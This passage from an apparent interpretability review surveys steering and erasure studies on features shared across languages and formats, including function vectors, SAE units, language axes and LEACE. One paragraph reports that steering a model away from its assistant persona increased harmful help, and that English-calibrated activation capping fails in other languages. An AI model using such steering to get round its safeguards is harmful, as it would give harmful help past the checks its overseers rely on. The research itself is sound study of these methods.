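"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts led to the right relation in the wrong language. The one from multiple-choice prompts made the model open a bracket, as it would before writing the letter of an option. Concept vectors from all three formats raised "sweet" the most.

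Function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so the language information in these vectors seems to be a general signal for translation or a foreign language.

To check that the concept vectors don't just represent "English antonym", Opiełka and colleagues also wrote ambiguous prompts that mix Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive), so the model took the antonym relation from the vector and the language from the prompt.

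"Salty" is a single query, and the table uses the layer where each vector worked best. Across all seven relations, function vectors had larger effects when they came from the same format as the prompt, while concept vectors more often kept a positive effect when they came from a different format.

Opiełka and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs after steering with vectors from two different formats. The divergence was lower for concept vectors, but weak vectors also tend to score low on this measure, since a vector with no effect would score zero. Weakness can't explain the result for "salty", where the concept vectors raised the right answer by 35 to 54 points.

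### Weak effects are not zero effects

Concept vectors hardly worked when the prompt contained no examples. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), compared them with function vectors on such prompts. Function vectors led to the right answer in about 50% of cases in the smaller Llama model and 58% in the larger one, while concept vectors did so in 14% and 2%.

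The concept vectors therefore could not start a task on their own, but they could strengthen a relation that the prompt already contained, so they have a weak causal effect. In their poster for the 2026 study, Opiełka and colleagues write more strongly that the abstract representations "are not the ones driving" performance. This is fair as a comparison with function vectors, but it doesn't mean that the invariant heads have no influence.

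The size of that influence in ordinary use is unknown, because Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them. Transfer between question formats also depended on the set-up. The 2025 study used different numbers of heads and fixed layers. In that study, concept vectors from French prompts worked about as well as those from English prompts, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect.

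### What patching one head at a time can miss

Patching one head at a time finds heads that can restore the answer alone, so it would miss invariant heads that are necessary but only work together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives some reason to expect heads to work together. It reports that a model's ability to learn from its prompt depends in a complicated way on which heads are missing, rather than being the sum of each head's separate contribution.

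The RSA score can also miss relevant heads, because it is highest for heads that distinguish all seven relations. Suppose a head perfectly separates antonym prompts from all others in every format but gives the same output for the other six relations. It would score only about 0.23 on the 1,050 prompts, while a head that gives each relation its own output would score 1. A model could rely on heads that each distinguish a single relation, and the list of invariant heads would omit them. Opiełka and colleagues suggest scoring each relation separately in future work.

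The most direct test is to remove the invariant heads together. The earlier 2026 study didn't do this, but a follow-up did for a different task. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models sequences such as "hat hat hat pen hat hat hat", which the model should continue with "pen". They scored heads for how consistently they represent the abstract pattern across English words, German words, symbols and two question formats, and also estimated each head's AIE. Then, for each of the two measures, they set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting with the highest-scoring heads.

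In all 17 models, removing invariant heads reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random heads. On average, the additional loss peaked at 20.7 percentage points, with 19.5% of the heads removed. For function vector heads, it peaked at 42.6 points, with only 12.5% removed. The invariant heads as a group therefore matter for this task, though less than the function vector heads.

It is less clear that the invariant heads matter because they are invariant. In the larger Llama model, 19.5% of the heads is about 1,000, and a group of that size probably includes many function vector heads. The random heads also came from all layers, while the 150 most invariant heads in this model were in layers 22 to 39 of 80. Another result from the same study suggests that location matters a lot. Removing 800 heads that attend to the odd element in a sequence lowered accuracy by 8 points, but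 removing 130 such heads, chosen mostly from the middle layers, lowered it by 15 points.

### Detection followed by execution, or a backup

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for why models have both kinds of head. The first is that the invariant heads detect the relation and the function vector heads execute it. They compare this division to features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, some of which are active when a text mentions capital cities and others just before the model names one. SAE researchers similarly distinguish units that respond to the input from units that affect the output. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) also describes learning from examples as encoding a task and then decoding it. The two abilities emerged together in a small transformer trained on artificial tasks.

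The 2025 study found that concept vectors could represent the right relation even when the model answered wrongly, as one would expect if the model can detect the relation but fail at a later step. Pinier and colleagues found something similar when they removed 130 heads that attend to repeated elements. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65%, but a classifier still identified the pattern every time from the outputs of later invariant heads.

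The patching results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If function vector heads get the relation from invariant heads, restoring an invariant head should recover at least part of the answer, unless several have to be restored together. The two kinds of head are also in similar layers, so invariant heads have little opportunity to pass information to function vector heads.

The failure on prompts without examples is less of a problem. Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. A concept vector might determine which examples these heads use, in which case it would have no effect on prompts without examples. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by adding a concept vector and checking whether the outputs of the function vector heads change.

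In the second explanation, the invariant heads are a backup that works independently of the function vector heads. This is plausible because models can partly compensate for disabled components, and it would explain why patching the invariant heads has so little effect. If the invariant heads are only a backup, removing them from an intact model should do little harm. Pinier and colleagues' results count against this explanation, unless the harm came from function vector heads in the same group or from the layers involved. A better test would be to remove the function vector heads first and then the invariant heads.

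### Why heads that drive the answer may have to carry format

The English, French and multiple-choice prompts about BOOK need different answers, so by the last layer the vector at the last position has to encode the format as well as the concept.

If a head adds the same vector in every format and that vector acts directly on the output, it will promote the same tokens each time, including the English word "sweet" in a French prompt. The head can help produce the right answer in every format only if later layers combine its output with information about the format. A search for heads that promote the right answer will therefore tend to find heads that already carry some of that information.

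Two results fit this argument. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to change the output language. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, patched function vector heads in Llama 2 7B from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

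Feucht and colleagues also found heads that are independent of language and important for the answer. They ranked heads by how much each raises the probability of a later token in a word, such as "ax" in "waxwing", because a large increase suggests that the head copies the whole word and not just the next token. When they patched the outputs of the top 80 heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for another word, the model answered with the Chinese word for "child". Removing these heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying random tokens.

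Invariant heads can therefore also be causally important. These heads carry the meaning of a word, whereas Opiełka and colleagues looked for relations. Feucht and colleagues also changed the language but not the question format. The heads depend on other components for the output language, as we would expect from the argument about format.

However, the argument holds strictly only for the last layer, and function vector heads are mostly in the middle. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors stopped working when added in late layers, so the vectors seem to trigger later computations rather than write the answer directly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* supports this with 12 tasks and six models. Function vectors routinely steered the models even when converting any intermediate layer's activations directly into token probabilities did not reveal the right answer.

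The kind of token in the answer doesn't fully explain the role of format either. When Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice examples so that the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, the function vectors still grouped by format. A likelier reason is that a multiple-choice question requires the model to find the answer in the prompt, while an open-ended one requires it to produce a new word. In the 2025 study, function vector heads were especially sensitive to this difference.

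### Instructions and examples

Function vectors also differ when a prompt gives the task as an instruction instead of examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of prompt on about 50 tasks. For one task, the prompts either listed countries and their capitals or gave an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". They ranked the attention heads by their effect separately for each kind of prompt.

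The two lists shared 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in those with 8 billion. Chance would give less than one, but most of the heads were still different. Adding both function vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either alone, which is consistent with their containing different information. In some models and tests, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector.

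Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out a common representation. Their method selects heads only by effect, so it would probably miss heads like those in the concept vectors.

### "Previous" and "next"

Some relations may have no invariant representation. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that represent "previous" and "next" in three kinds of prompt. In the first, the model had to name the neighbour of an item in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday. The other two contained a row of symbols with either letters or words among them, and the model had to name the letter or word before or after an asterisk.

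The best RSA score for "previous" and "next" was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations (antonyms, categories and translation). Even perfect separation would give only about 0.87 for "previous" and "next" and 0.82 for the verbal relations, because the list of matching pairs contains only zeros and ones, while the similarities take many different values. The heads were therefore close to the maximum for the verbal relations and far from it for "previous" and "next".

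Yet the larger Llama model answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly and 62% of those about asterisks. It must have used something more specific to each kind of prompt. Opiełka and colleagues argue that this limits how well the model generalises. They tested it on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", where the prompt also states the order of the alphabet. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% when its order changed slightly and 0% when it changed a lot.

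The comparison is not entirely fair, because the prompts differ in more than form. The model must recall that Tuesday follows Monday but search the prompt for the word after an asterisk. English uses "next" for both, but a model could reasonably represent them as two relations. The method also detects only similarities between whole head outputs, so it could miss a shared representation that is non-linear or makes up a small part of each output.

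## Steering with invariant features

Steering experiments often use strong interventions, as those of Opiełka and colleagues did, which makes it harder to tell whether a model uses a feature without steering.

### What a steering result can show

In the simplest case, a researcher picks a direction *v* of length 1 and a dose α, and replaces the activation *h* at some layer with

*h*_new = *h* + α*v*.

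If the model then starts writing about books, its later layers can respond to *v*, but they may not do so in ordinary use. For example, steering along the dormant value in Makelov and colleagues' small network would reliably change the output, even though that value never contributes to a normal answer.

The size of the dose also matters, because later layers are not linear and may respond very differently to a very large vector than to a small one. A natural unit for the dose is the average difference in *h · v* between texts that involve the concept and texts that don't. Adding one unit to the activation for a LEMON text raises its value along *v* to roughly that of a BOOK text. Adding ten units moves the activation outside the range that ordinary texts produce.

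A failure to steer is also hard to interpret, because the intervention may be too weak or applied at the wrong layer or token position. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, vectors for topics and for output languages worked in only 20% to 40% of layers on average. Jayabahu's truth direction completely controlled one model's answers at layer 24 but had little effect at layer 32.

A good steering test adds the feature vector at several strengths, both positive and negative. It also tries random vectors of the same length for comparison, since any large disturbance can change the output. Finally, it checks that the text stays coherent, because a model that only repeats "book" would score very well on a count of book-related words.

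### Detecting a concept and promoting it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish SAE units that respond to something in the input from units that promote something in the output. They sampled 100 units from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each unit, they converted its decoder direction directly into token scores and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

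The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the unit most strongly that also appear on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and sharply increased the unit's activity. The score is

S_out = P_after − P_before, where P = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) × *p*.

Here *p* and *r* are the probability and rank of the listed token that the model ranks highest, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the intervention makes "hair" the most likely next word with a probability of 0.8, and the model would almost never have chosen a listed token without it, the score is about 0.8.

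A unit in layer 8 active on words such as "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When steered strongly with this unit, the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A unit for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right steering strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it repeated "hair" over and over.

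Few units scored high on both measures. Units in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Both scores were low in the layers between. The units that did score high on both often steered the model awkwardly. For example, one for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then tested whether choosing units by output score improves steering on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is zero if any of them is zero, so incoherent text cannot do well. The scores below are for the larger model:

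| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE units, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE units, Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE units with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the scores in the first row. Relative to their own rerun, the improvement was a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. In a separate test, choosing units by output score roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the generated texts. Some of that gain is expected, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

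Invariance is also an input-side test, since it measures when a feature is active, not what the feature does. But Arad and colleagues' results don't show that invariant features steer badly, because their input score measures something narrower than invariance. The score is high for units tied to particular tokens, whereas a good BOOK feature would also be active on a description of a book that never uses the word. However, Karne found the most overlap between languages in the lower-middle layers, where units may have little direct effect on the next token. Choosing units by invariance alone could therefore favour units that steer poorly.

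The output score can also miss invariant features, because it uses a fixed list of tokens and one English prompt. For example, it could miss a feature that helps produce "b" when the BOOK prompt is a multiple-choice question.

Choosing units by what activates them worked much better in Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They matched units in Gemma 2 9B with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts in 11 online forums. A unit matched a tag well if it was often active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. These two conditions resemble the two halves of the invariance criterion, since people write about baseball in many different ways.

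For several forums, the selected units steered about as well on AxBench as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Jørgensen and Hansen also used the output score to filter units, but leaving it out lowered performance only modestly. Part of the improvement over earlier results may come from the tags, which are simpler than the usual automatic labels, since prompting also did better with them. Even so, careful input-side selection can evidently find units that affect the output.

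### Stable activity with variable effects

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish value-like units, which carry a piece of information such as a city's country, from pointer-like units, which support an operation such as copying a word. They chose the names by analogy with programming. They studied three kinds of SAE at one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

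To find the pointer-like units, they used four tasks: copying the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt, recognising which label goes with certain trigger words, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating single words. Each task had 50,000 examples in 1,000 families of prompts. A unit qualified if it was active on at least 90% of the examples and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the families. This is close to the first half of the invariance criterion, but it doesn't require the unit to be inactive elsewhere. Between 4 and 78 units qualified for each combination of task and SAE.

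These units affected the model's answers. Hoang and colleagues removed all of a task's units together and tested the model on examples it had previously answered correctly. For one SAE, removing 14 units lowered translation accuracy to 72.9%, while removing 14 control units with similar activity left it at 98.2% on average. In all 12 combinations, removing the selected units lowered accuracy more than removing the controls, with drops of between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points.

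However, the individual units rarely had a consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues removed one unit at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If a unit always promotes the same tokens, these changes point in the same direction. They did so for only 3 of the 239 pointer-like units. Another 3 had effects confined to a few directions, and the rest showed no simple pattern.

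Value-like units, selected because they could change the country the model associates with a city, were somewhat more regular. Of the 10,632 units with enough data, 25 had a single direction of effect, and about 19% had some other simple structure, usually with several directions.

A feature for a relation such as "is the antonym of" should promote different tokens in different contexts. Function vectors do this even though they are fixed, so the variable effects are only weak evidence for Hoang and colleagues' suggestion that fixed steering vectors may be insufficient for operations such as copying. The effects do show that a unit can be active throughout a set of rewrites but affect the output differently across them, so anyone who selects units by invariance should measure their effects in each language and format.

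### Paper losses and realised losses

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested a direction that was easy to read but did not reliably steer the model. They studied the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, which they could still win back, and less after a realized loss, which is settled. Walsh and Barkett asked whether a language model represents the difference between these two kinds of loss and uses it when deciding how much to bet.

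They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or settled, on subjects such as investments, expense claims, academic work and casinos. Using 756 pairs, they subtracted the average activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The settled version had the higher value along this direction in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked for a risky decision. The direction worked across several subjects, but it may reflect a broad contrast between open and closed matters.

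In the steering test, the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at the last token of 648 prompts and compared the model's answers with those it gave without steering. A positive dose pushes towards "settled" and a negative one towards "open".

| Dose | Usable comparisons | Mean change in wager | Mean change in risk level |
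|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 478 | 11.80 | 0.094 |
| 50 | 476 | 7.24 | 0.013 |
| 75 | 483 | 8.21 | −0.025 |
| 100 | 478 | 15.24 | −0.050 |
| 150 | 473 | 12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. The mean wager rose slightly at both positive and negative doses, which suggests a general disturbance more than an effect of the concept. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help confirm this. The mean risk level moved in opposite directions at the two ends of the dose range, but by less than a tenth of a point.

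The doses seem reasonable. In the prompts about risky decisions, the settled and open versions differed by an average of 137 along the direction. If that figure is on the same scale as the doses, a dose of 150 is slightly larger than the natural difference, so a model that relied on this direction for its wagers should have responded. But Walsh and Barkett tested only one layer and one token position, and they note that other choices might work better.

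It may also be that the status of an outcome hardly affects this model's wagers, which would leave little for the direction to control. Within pairs, the difference along the direction barely correlated with the difference in wagers (0.07). Walsh and Barkett's main behavioural results pool 25 models, which reacted to the framing but not as people do.

They also asked the model directly whether each outcome was realised or still on paper. It answered "realised" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% with a dose of 100 and 12.0% with a dose of −100, so the direction had a small effect of the expected kind. However, the model's accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. The model seems to have made little use of the information even when asked only about that.

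### A direction that changes under translation

The direction that separates English from Chinese fails any invariance test that includes translation, because its value has to change when the language does. Srivastav (2026) showed in *Steering the Language Axis* that such directions can still control a model's output language. The study covers seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and every pairing of English, Chinese and Spanish.

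Srivastav ran 10,000 or 20,000 translated sentence pairs through each model and used PCA to find the main directions of variation at each layer. The language axis is whichever of these directions best separates the two languages. The dose is a multiple of the average difference between the languages, so a dose of 1 is the natural unit described above.

At layer 18 of a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, steering along the language axis towards Chinese with a dose of 5 made 99.4% of output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering in the other direction reduced the Chinese share to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 86.6%. A smaller dose of 1 at layer 20 was also enough to turn Spanish output entirely into Chinese, with little repetition.

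Steering could also switch all four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters completely between English and Chinese, but the best layers differed by model, language pair and direction. Switching to English was easier than switching away from it in every comparison. In one 9-billion-parameter model, 82.5% of the steered texts were successful and not too repetitive when the target was English, but only 6.6% when it was Chinese. Random vectors also pushed some of the larger Qwen models towards English. A switch to English is therefore weaker evidence for a language axis than a switch to Chinese, because models may default to English when disturbed.

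When Srivastav removed the axis from early or middle layers of the smaller Qwen model, Chinese answers stayed Chinese. Removing it from the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%. Adding to the axis can therefore change the language even at layers where the model doesn't depend on it. Srivastav concludes that the axis is one useful part of a broader representation of language.

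The study also shows why coherence checks matter. On 200 multiple-choice science questions in English, Srivastav steered the smaller Qwen model towards Chinese and counted the correct answers:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
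| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering was the best method when judged only by language. With moderate steering, 92.5% of the valid answers were correct, so steering mainly damaged the format of the answers rather than the reasoning.

Invariance may still be relevant to control despite these results. For the concept IN CHINESE, translation into English counts as a change of meaning, so the feature should be tested for invariance under paraphrase within Chinese. The language axis may well pass that test. But a researcher who looks for important features by comparing translations will discard it, even though the output depends on it heavily.

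### Vectors from one language in another

If a concept has the same direction across languages, a vector from one language should steer the model in others. Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) with idioms, metaphors, irony and sarcasm in six languages. For each language and figure of speech, they subtracted the average activation for literal image captions from the average for figurative sentences. They then added the vector while a model continued a literal caption in another language, and had a second model judge whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

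Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, steering raised the rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. The change was a statistically significant increase in 233 combinations and a significant decrease in 6. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphors, about 5 for idioms and irony, and 1 for sarcasm. When Liu and colleagues steered each language with its own vector, random vectors usually left the rate close to its unsteered level. Steering made the texts less coherent on average but increased the share that were both figurative and at least understandable.

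To find out what the languages share, Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors from all the other languages. They also removed this average's direction from the target language's own vector, which leaves the part specific to that language. They scaled all the vectors to the same length. The table gives the percentage of texts from Qwen3-8B with the intended figure of speech:

| Target language | No steering | Own vector | Average of other languages | Language-specific part |
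|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

For English, Spanish and German, the shared part steered better than the language's own vector, and the language-specific part had little or no effect. This is some of the best evidence that an invariant component can be the useful one. But in Chinese and Italian, the language-specific part also worked well. Across all four models, the average matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of 24 cases, and the language-specific part did worse than it in all 24.

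A steering vector can fail to transfer for more than one reason, as the Bengali results show. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate of the intended figure of speech in other languages by 18.9 points, but vectors from other languages had no positive effect on Bengali text. Bengali's own vector also had little effect there, and even an explicit instruction produced the intended figure of speech only 20.8% of the time, so the model may just be bad at writing figurative Bengali. In Qwen3-32B, Bengali's own vector reached 9.0% while vectors from other languages reached only 2.6%, so in that model some of the effect was lost in transfer.

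The shared part may not be specific to each figure of speech. Averages of vectors for other figures of speech also raised the rate, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may partly reflect genre or register. The effect remained positive on average when they replaced the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets. The added vectors were large, each about as long as a typical activation, so the results don't show how much the models rely on the shared direction when they write metaphors unprompted.

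Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) found in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that vectors from different languages pointed in quite different directions but steered almost equally well. In each of 31 languages, they computed a vector that separates Qwen3-32B's usual behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when it plays a character. Cosine similarity with the English vector ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Sampling noise explains little of the difference between languages, because two separate computations agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

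The steering test gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, with an instruction to play an immoral character. Without steering, the model gave useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away from it raised it to 57.7%. Each language's own vector worked slightly better than the English one. When steering away from the assistant, it led to 2.1 points more harmful help on average. When steering towards the assistant, the only significant difference was 1.8 points, at the lowest steering strength. These small differences fit the geometry, since a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.74 to another language's vector has about three quarters of its length along that vector's direction.

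Values along the English direction varied much more across languages than its steering effect did. Activation capping, a safety method, raises the value whenever it falls below a threshold set using English texts. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's normal state was above this threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The English vector would therefore fail a strict invariance test, although it can steer in other languages. Using it to monitor or cap the model would require a separate threshold for each language.

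Other studies also report partial transfer. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that vectors transfer better between languages with similar representations. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors that improved performance in one language also helped in related ones. Yoo and colleagues cite successful transfers of English vectors for logical reasoning and for refusing harmful requests, but also a study in which an English refusal signal was only weakly present in four African languages.

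The evidence on phrasing is also mixed. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a steering vector's effect varied with the wording of the prompt and sometimes went in the wrong direction. But in *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026), steering with a vector that makes an audio model transcribe speech roughly halved the variation in transcription quality between differently worded prompts. The vector also worked on recordings from a different collection. A random vector of the same length could not make the model transcribe without a prompt.

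## Erasing and ablating features shared across languages

Steering adds something to the activations, so it can show that later layers respond to a feature, but not that the model relies on it. Erasure can test whether it does. If removing all information about BOOK from the activations stops the model from answering "book", the answer depended on that information. If the model still answers "book", it may not have been using the information. Both conclusions assume that the erasure removed everything about BOOK and little else, which is hard to do.

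### Two ways to remove a concept

In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, the researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, then removes from every activation the component along the direction the classifier uses. The researcher then trains a new classifier on what is left, removes the component along its direction too, and repeats this until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

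LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. It finds the transformation that makes the covariance between the activations and the concept's label zero while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, give the general formula. For a concept with two values, such as BOOK and LEMON, it reduces to

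*h*_new = *h* − *d* · (*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)) / (*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*).

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and *d* is the covariance between the activation and the label. The vector *d* points from the average LEMON activation towards the average BOOK activation.

A made-up example with two coordinates shows how the methods differ. The second coordinate is 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones. The first coordinate equals the second plus 1 if the text is about a book, or the second minus 1 if it is about a lemon. All four combinations of formality and topic are equally common.

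| Text | Activation | After one INLP step | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, formal | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Book, informal | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Lemon, formal | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Lemon, informal | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The first INLP classifier uses the difference between the coordinates, which separates books from lemons perfectly. After that direction is removed, book texts still have a higher average than lemon texts, and a second classifier can label three of the four texts correctly. Removing the second direction moves every text to (0, 0), which also destroys the information about formality. LEACE subtracts (1, 0) from the book texts and adds it to the lemon texts, which makes the two subjects indistinguishable but preserves the information about formality. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so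 INLP does far less damage to them, but it can still remove more than necessary.

### What "erased" guarantees

After LEACE, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that gives every text the same probability. This guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the transformation, and it does not cover nonlinear probes. Suppose BOOK texts have the values 2 and −2 along some direction, and LEMON texts have 1 and −1. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives every text a probability of 50%. But a probe that uses the absolute value can tell the subjects apart. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they might do the same.

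The guarantee also applies only at the layer and token positions where the researcher erases the concept. If BOOK is erased from the last position at layer 16, attention heads in layer 17 can copy it back from earlier tokens, such as "pages" or "read".

Complete removal can also take out too much. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. One coordinate of the activation encodes grammatical number and the other encodes the verb. If we erase only the number coordinate, the verb still reveals the number perfectly, so removing all information about number requires erasing the verb too. If the model then fails, we can't tell whether it needed the number or the verb.

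Guerner and colleagues instead combine the part of one activation that represents grammatical number with the remaining part of another, which breaks the correlation between the two parts. They then measure how much each part reveals about number. A good subspace should contain all the information about the concept and nothing else, while the rest of the activation should keep all other information and reveal nothing about the concept. By this test, a single direction found with LEACE held a large share of the information about verbal number in English. Changing the value along that direction also controlled whether two language models produced singular or plural words. The same approach failed to control grammatical gender in French.

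### From erasure to behaviour

If a probe fails after erasure, the removal worked, at least for that probe. To learn whether the model used the concept, researchers have to run the rest of the model on the edited activations and see how its predictions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) traces this behavioural test to amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The main lesson of amnesic probing was that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can read. *Beyond Accuracy* also cites a 2025 comparison in which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues stress that a useful causal test requires selective erasure, because broadly distorting the activations can change the output for unrelated reasons.

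A convincing test of a feature shared across languages would remove that feature alone, confirm that new probes cannot recover the concept, and show that the model gets worse at using the concept in every language. The studies below each do part of this.

### Grammar features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) come close to testing the invariance criterion directly in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They studied concepts such as number, gender and tense in two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya 23, which was designed for 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a linear probe on layer 16 activations summed over each sentence's tokens. They then split the same activations into SAE units and estimated how much each unit contributed to the probe's score.

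Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 most influential units for each probe. For some concepts, up to half of these units were the same across languages. One unit was among the most influential for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. They called a unit multilingual if it was among the 32 for at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual units lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%.

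Brinkmann and colleagues had chosen the units for their influence on the probes, so some loss of accuracy was inevitable. A quarter of the units accounted for nearly all of the loss, which is more informative because it shows that the probes for different languages relied mostly on the same few units. These probes had been trained on intact activations, however, and a new probe trained on the remaining units might have found the same concepts there.

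The ablation also does not show how Llama's own writing would change. To test that, Brinkmann and colleagues had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single multilingual unit to a multiple of its highest normal activity, for example to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one. They then gave the finished translation to the unedited model and checked whether the probe's label had changed. Changing one unit often changed the tense, number or gender, and the labels for other concepts rarely changed. For some concepts, though, one unit was often not enough.

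These edits show that the shared units can influence the output in several languages, but the edits have the usual problems of steering experiments. Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the strength separately for each concept and language, and some edits produced nonsense. Some units with a strong effect on a probe also had no similar effect on the generated text. The researchers did not ablate the shared units and check whether the model still chose "were" after "The parents near the cars", which would have tested whether the model's own grammar depends on those units.

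In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested this kind of dependence, though in English. In seven models, they identified the units that respond most to 67 grammatical phenomena. The same units responded across different sentences, and the models' performance depended on them.

The grammar features are also hard to ablate selectively. In Brinkmann and colleagues' study, two grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual units on average, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. This makes sense, since a word such as French *il* marks both. Ablating all the units for masculine gender would therefore also remove many of the units for singular number.

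### Removing gender learned from another language

*Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) shows why it matters whether a new probe can recover the concept. The study ran short biographies in English, French and Spanish through multilingual BERT, an early model with 110 million parameters, and averaged the last layer's vectors for each text. Linear probes for the person's gender transferred well between languages. On English texts, the probe trained on English was right 99.3% of the time, the one trained on French 98.1%, and the one trained on Spanish 97.3%.

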